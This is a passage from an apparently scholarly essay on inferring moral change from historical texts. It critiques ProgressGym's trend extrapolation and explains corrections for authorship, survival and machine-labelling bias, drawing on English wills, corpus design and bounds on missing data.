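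ProgressGym's stated aim is to learn the "mechanics" of moral progress, but its method falls well short. Fitting a line to two centuries of answers doesn't show why the answers changed. If Anderson is right that resistance by people outside the elite did much to change minds, many of the causes are also missing from the texts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules are unlikely to capture how moral progress works, and they present their own rules as starting points.

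They also concede that extrapolation can't supply new moral concepts, which they think have been a primary force in moral progress. It can only strengthen, weaken or reverse answers to questions that someone has already written. In 1975, activists in Ithaca, New York, popularised the term "sexual harassment" after a university employee, Carmita Wood, left her job because of a supervisor's behaviour. A program that extrapolated from earlier books might have predicted more concern for fairness at work. But it could not have predicted a change of opinion about sexual harassment unless someone had included a question about it, and the people most likely to think of that question had published very little.

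Slides for PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym* propose combining historical data with a "reflection-driven" approach, in which AI systems help with moral philosophy. The slides describe the historical data as more objective and reflection as more powerful. Qiu now focuses on how AI can support human truth-seeking and moral progress, according to Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu*. An AI system that reasons about ethics could propose a concept found in none of its training texts, and people could examine the argument for it, which they can't do with a number extrapolated from a parabola.

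## How far can the biases be corrected?

Extrapolation can magnify the bias in a corpus, so it matters how much of that bias researchers can remove first. The easiest remedy is to give some texts more weight than others. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. They sort respondents into groups and weight each group so that its share of the sample matches its share of the population.

### Giving rare authors more weight

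Suppose working people make up half of a population but wrote only 50 of the 1,000 documents in a corpus. Each document's weight is its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the corpus. That gives 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 for working people's documents and 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53 for the rest. If 60% of the working people's documents support a reform and 20% of the others do, average support is 22% before weighting and 40% after.

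The price is precision, because half of the answer now depends on 50 documents. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted documents that would give the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (50 × 10² + 950 × 0.53²) ≈ 190.

The margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 7. Even that is too low, since the formula treats the 50 documents as the work of 50 people. If one radical wrote ten of them, their writing would make up a tenth of the weighted total.

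Weighting can't help a group that left no texts, because there is nothing to weight. It also treats the few members of a group who wrote as typical of those who didn't. Most people who wrote slave narratives published before the Civil War had escaped to the North. Weighting their books to represent nearly four million enslaved people would still leave a sample made up largely of people who had escaped.

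Economic historians have used this kind of weighting more successfully to find out what men did for a living. *Male occupational descriptors in testamentary documents*, by the Cambridge population history group Campop, describes a database of over 800,000 men whose occupations appear in English and Welsh wills and related papers from 1600 to 1850. Roughly four in five male householders in England left no such papers. In Cheshire around 1817, a farmer was four times as likely to leave them as a butcher, twelve times as likely as a weaver and 25 times as likely as a labourer. Going through the church courts took money and effort, and people with little to bequeath had little reason to do it.

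The Cambridge researchers compared the wills with parish registers from the same places and years, because the registers give a much fairer picture of men's occupations. If an index of wills lists 100 farmers and 8 labourers, multiplying the labourers by a correction ratio of 25 gives the equivalent of 200. Registers that record occupations are patchy before 1813 and almost non-existent before 1700, so the corrected wills fill the gaps.

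This correction works well for counting labourers, but much less well for learning what they thought. A labourer with property to leave had probably done better than his neighbours, and the correction would count his opinions 25 times.

Wallis, Colson and Chilosi checked two biases in these records in *Online Appendix S2*, a supplement to their work on the British economy. One was that townspeople were overrepresented among the dead, because adults in London died at about 1.18 times the national rate. Adjusting for this changed agriculture's share of the workforce by less than 2 percentage points on average.

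The other bias, towards wealthy people, was harder to estimate. The researchers looked at how the mix of occupations changed when a larger share of the dead left wills, then projected what the mix would be if everyone had left one. In one version, they let this relationship vary by decade and found that wider coverage went with more farming in the late sixteenth century, less in the late seventeenth, and much more after 1760. Applying a correction from one century to another could therefore shift the result in the wrong direction.

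### Controlling the mix of texts

The makers of a corpus can fix its mix of texts in advance instead of reweighting it afterwards. Mark Davies, who created the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), fixed its share of fiction and kept nearly the same balance from decade to decade among 24 categories of non-fiction book, such as history, religion and technology. This guards against the composition effects that distort Google Books.

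Holding genre constant has changed some trends but not others. The growing attention to recent years seen in Google Books disappears in the 2012 fiction set, but the flat trend in negativity towards stigmatised groups also appears in COHA.

A corpus with a constant mix of genres can still change in other ways. According to *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English*, the fiction from before 1930 comes largely from Project Gutenberg, while most of the fiction from 1930 to 1990 comes from books scanned separately. Project Gutenberg's volunteers tend to pick books that someone still wants to read, so the earlier novels may have been selected for their appeal to later readers in a way that the later novels weren't. If so, the corpus would make the novels of 1900 look closer to modern morality than they were, and any moral shift around 1930 would be suspect. Researchers could check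 this by comparing Gutenberg's novels with a random sample of library scans from the same years.

Holding each genre's share of the corpus fixed can also remove real change. If readers gave up sermons for novels, that switch was part of the change in their moral reading, and a balanced corpus doesn't show it.

Good records about each text allow other corrections. Authors' names and birth years let researchers separate changes in the mix of authors from changes within each group. The directories that Beelen and colleagues compared with digitised newspapers could also supply weights, because they give the price and politics of papers that nobody has scanned. If penny Liberal papers were half as common in the scans as in the directories, each scanned one could count double.

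Such comparisons reduce the bias from survival and scanning, but not authorship bias. Even a complete set of Victorian newspapers would contain only what editors chose to print.

### Wills as a check on published books

Researchers need other kinds of document to learn about people who published nothing. Hannah Bonoist, a London midwife, made a will in 1758 and signed it with a mark. Vine (2024), in *What's in an early modern will?*, notes that she left little other trace in the historical record. Bonoist began by resigning her soul to Almighty God and hoping for salvation through Jesus Christ. She then dealt with her possessions, including a looking glass, a gold wedding ring and her best mantle (a kind of cloak or gown). She asked a friend to divide her linen between her two daughters "in an Impartial manner". This request is a small piece of evidence about fairness from someone who would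 never have published her views on it.

According to a seminar notice from the University of Hong Kong, Neil Cummins and Aurelius Noble have analysed the full text of about 36,000 English wills from 1300 to 1850. They distinguish "nominal" religiosity, the conventional statements of belief at the start of a will, from "real" religiosity, which consists of gifts to religious bodies and later religious statements that don't follow a template. A program searches each part separately for words such as "God", "Jesus" and "soul", and the researchers combine the results into scores from 0 to 100. Bonoist's will should score well for nominal religiosity, since its opening contains all three words, but close to zero for real religiosity, because she left nothing to a church and didn't mention religion again.

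Nominal religiosity rose from about 20 to about 60 between 1400 and 1650, but charitable giving in wills seems to have declined after the Reformation. Takahashi (2007), in *English Wills in Their Historical Context*, cites the historian Ralph Houlbrooke, who observed that gifts to the poor and the community were prominent in wills around the Reformation but had almost disappeared by the late seventeenth century. Houlbrooke based this on reading many wills, not on counting the gifts. Part of the decline may not reflect moral change, because England introduced compulsory taxes for poor relief around 1600, which gave people less reason to leave money for it.

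Still, a program that counted every "God" in these wills without separating the two parts would mostly measure a convention. Religious language in the prefaces and dedications of books could also be mostly conventional, which could explain part of the sixteenth-century peak in religion that Qiu and colleagues found.

Wills have selection problems of their own. Takahashi counted them across England:

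| Period | Wills |
|---|---|
| Before 1400 | up to 6,000 |
| Fifteenth century | about 35,000 |
| Sixteenth century | more than 300,000 |
| Seventeenth century | about 600,000 |

Population growth can't explain most of this increase. Will-making spread to poorer people, and women's share of will-makers rose from around 10% in the late sixteenth century to around 20%. If these new will-makers relied more on a scribe's stock phrases, the rise in nominal religiosity could partly reflect the change in who made wills.

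Researchers could test this by comparing wills within each occupation, but they would lack occupations for many wills from the early sixteenth century, where they need the data most. Takahashi finds that in several local courts, about 20% of wills at the start of the century gave the person's status or occupation, compared with over 70% at the end.

The number of wills fell sharply during the Civil War, and Takahashi suggests that the people who still made them may have had more religious motives. If so, some of the piety at the curve's high point around 1650 reflects who was making wills rather than a more pious country.

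Other sources represent different people. Petitions and court records include many people who wrote nothing themselves, but these records mostly cover matters that a magistrate could decide. Diaries contain franker opinions, but only from people with the time and habit of writing. People of all classes used proverbs. Göttlich and colleagues describe work by Ash and Xue, who use language models to classify proverbs by values such as hard work and individualism during Britain's industrialisation. But educated collectors chose which proverbs to print, and a saying they wrote down in 1700 could already have been old.

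These sources are most useful when their biases differ from those of books. Photographs are one example. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* summarises a study by Hans-Joachim Voth and David Yanagizawa-Drott of American high-school yearbooks from 1930 to 2010. Male and female styles became more alike for decades, then grew apart again after the 1970s. The convergence fits the finding that novelists described men and women in increasingly similar terms, and the evidence comes from teenagers, few of whom had published anything. The later divergence doesn't fit, although hair and clothes needn't follow the same path as descriptions of character.

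### Prompts and separate models

The simplest remedy with a language model is to specify the speaker, such as a Dorset farm labourer in 1850. Chronologic's test with wrong author descriptions showed that a strong model uses such information. But *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* warns that such a prompt only partly prevents anachronism. The model imitates the period using modern knowledge, and it mixes in more modern material as its historical information runs out, which happens quickly for a farm labourer.

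Cheng, Kranz and Ahnert, whose work Göttlich and colleagues also describe, assign a model an identity in time and add checks to catch anachronisms. Such checks would catch a simulated labourer of 1850 who mentions a telephone, but not one who has the opinions of a bishop of 1850, because those opinions fit the period. The team now plans to train its own model on text from a restricted period.

Training separate models on different groups' writing would keep one group's views, such as a bishop's, out of another group's model. Researchers have already trained separate models for different periods. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (2021) describes models trained on books that the British Library had digitised. It divides the books at 1850, to separate the first industrial revolution from later developments, and also separates out the 1890s, when writers were questioning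 class and gender hierarchies.

Doing the same for social groups is hard because there is too little text. A model trained only on the published slave narratives could barely produce a coherent sentence. If researchers instead trained an existing model further on them, most of its output would still draw on what it had learned from other people's books.

### Correcting a machine's labels

Another remedy works very well on the narrower problem of labeling errors. When a program labels thousands of texts, a historian can check a random sample and use the errors found there to correct the overall result.

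*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* shows how a program's classification errors can bias an estimate, using the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. The register gives each person's sex, but the researchers had a simple program guess it from the name instead. The program rarely mistook a man for a woman, but it classed about a third of the women as men. Their lower incomes pulled down the men's average, so women seemed to earn about 51% less than men when the true figure was about 56%.

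The researchers then looked up the true sex of 326 people chosen at random. Using those records to correct the program's labels brought the estimate back to about 56%. The confidence interval was 36% narrower than the one from the 326 records alone, because the corrected estimate also used everyone else's data.

For a simple average, the method is

corrected average = average of the machine's labels − average error in the checked sample.

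Suppose a program marks 40% of 100,000 sermons as condemning slavery. A historian reads 500 of them and finds that 250 condemn it, although the program had marked only 200. The program's estimate is 10 points too low, so the corrected figure is 50%.

The historian has to draw the sermons at random, with a known chance of picking each one, rather than use a convenient set by well-known preachers. To correct a trend, the historian also needs a sample that covers every period well, because programs make more mistakes with older language. Projects commonly check between 500 and 3,000 texts, far fewer than the whole corpus contains.

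The human labels used to check a model also have to be right. In another test, researchers labelled 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books for six emotions and for irony, then compared their labels with those of GPT-5.5. The model's average accuracy on the emotions was 94%, but most paragraphs don't express any given emotion, so a program can be accurate by answering "no" most of the time. The model's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony. The researchers concede that they couldn't prove in advance that their own labels were better, so they defended them with a close reading of two paragraphs. Researchers would need to take the same care when labelling a satirical defence of slavery.

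None of this makes up for missing authors, because the historian draws the sample from the corpus. At best, the corrected figure matches what the historian would have found by reading every sermon in the corpus. If the corpus has no sermons by enslaved preachers, the sample of 500 won't either, and the errors found in it can't be used to infer what those preachers thought.

The method can sometimes fill in missing records, but only if people with the same known characteristics, such as age and trade, have the same mix of views whether or not their records survive. For authorship bias, this would mean that weavers who published held the same mix of views as weavers who never wrote, which is the point in doubt. The researchers say that such assumptions "do not sanitize the source".

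Word embeddings are also hard to validate, because no historian can look up the correct distance between "slavery" and a set of vice words. The researchers recommend checking that such a measure agrees with several independent kinds of evidence, and that it stays the same when only the genre, length or style of the texts changes. Xie and colleagues' result for "cheerfulness", which drifted towards vice, seems to fail the second check.

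### Putting bounds on the missing

Researchers can still calculate how much the missing people could change a result. Suppose one adult in five left texts, about the same as the share of male householders in the probate records, and the share of these writers who supported a reform rose from 40% to 60%. If nothing is known about everyone else, true support could have been anywhere from 8% to 88% at the start and from 12% to 92% at the end.

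That range is too wide to be useful, but modest assumptions narrow it. If the share of people who left texts stays the same,

true change = change among writers + share missing × change in the gap,

where the gap is support among the missing minus support among the writers. Here the true change is 20 + 0.8 × the change in the gap:

| Assumption about people who left no texts | Change in the whole population |
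|---|---|
| None | −76 to +84 points |
| Within 20 points of the writers in both years | −12 to +52 points |
| The same, and the gap changed by 10 points at most | +12 to +28 points |
| The gap didn't change | +20 points |

In most published graphs of moral change, researchers rely on the last row without saying so. If they reported the third row instead, they would still show a clear rise, and readers who distrusted the assumption could substitute their own.

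Researchers can also ask what would have to be true for the trend to vanish. In this example, support would have to fall by 5 points among people missing from the corpus while it rose by 20 among the writers. Evidence from outside the corpus can make that more or less believable. In Britain, an estimated fifth of men over 15 signed a petition against slavery in 1833, so a fall in support among people who never published seems unlikely. There may be no comparable evidence for an obscure question of sexual morality.

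Researchers can also put bounds on survivorship bias. In the earlier example of survival by later approval, 43% of the surviving texts opposed slavery because such texts were three times as likely to last. A researcher wouldn't know that factor, but might be confident that it was between one and three. Between 20% and 43% of all texts written would then have opposed slavery. If the share reached 60% in a later period from which nearly everything survives, it rose by between 17 and 40 points, so the researcher could tell that opposition grew without knowing exactly how much.

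Forecasts need much tighter bounds on error than histories do. Suppose each century's figure, on a scale from 0 to 100, could be off by up to 10 points in either direction, independently of the others. ProgressGym's straight-line forecast, which doubles the latest figure and subtracts the one before, could then be off by up to 30 points. A parabola extended by one century could be off by up to 70 points, and ProgressGym's parabola, which extends two centuries ahead, by up to 170.
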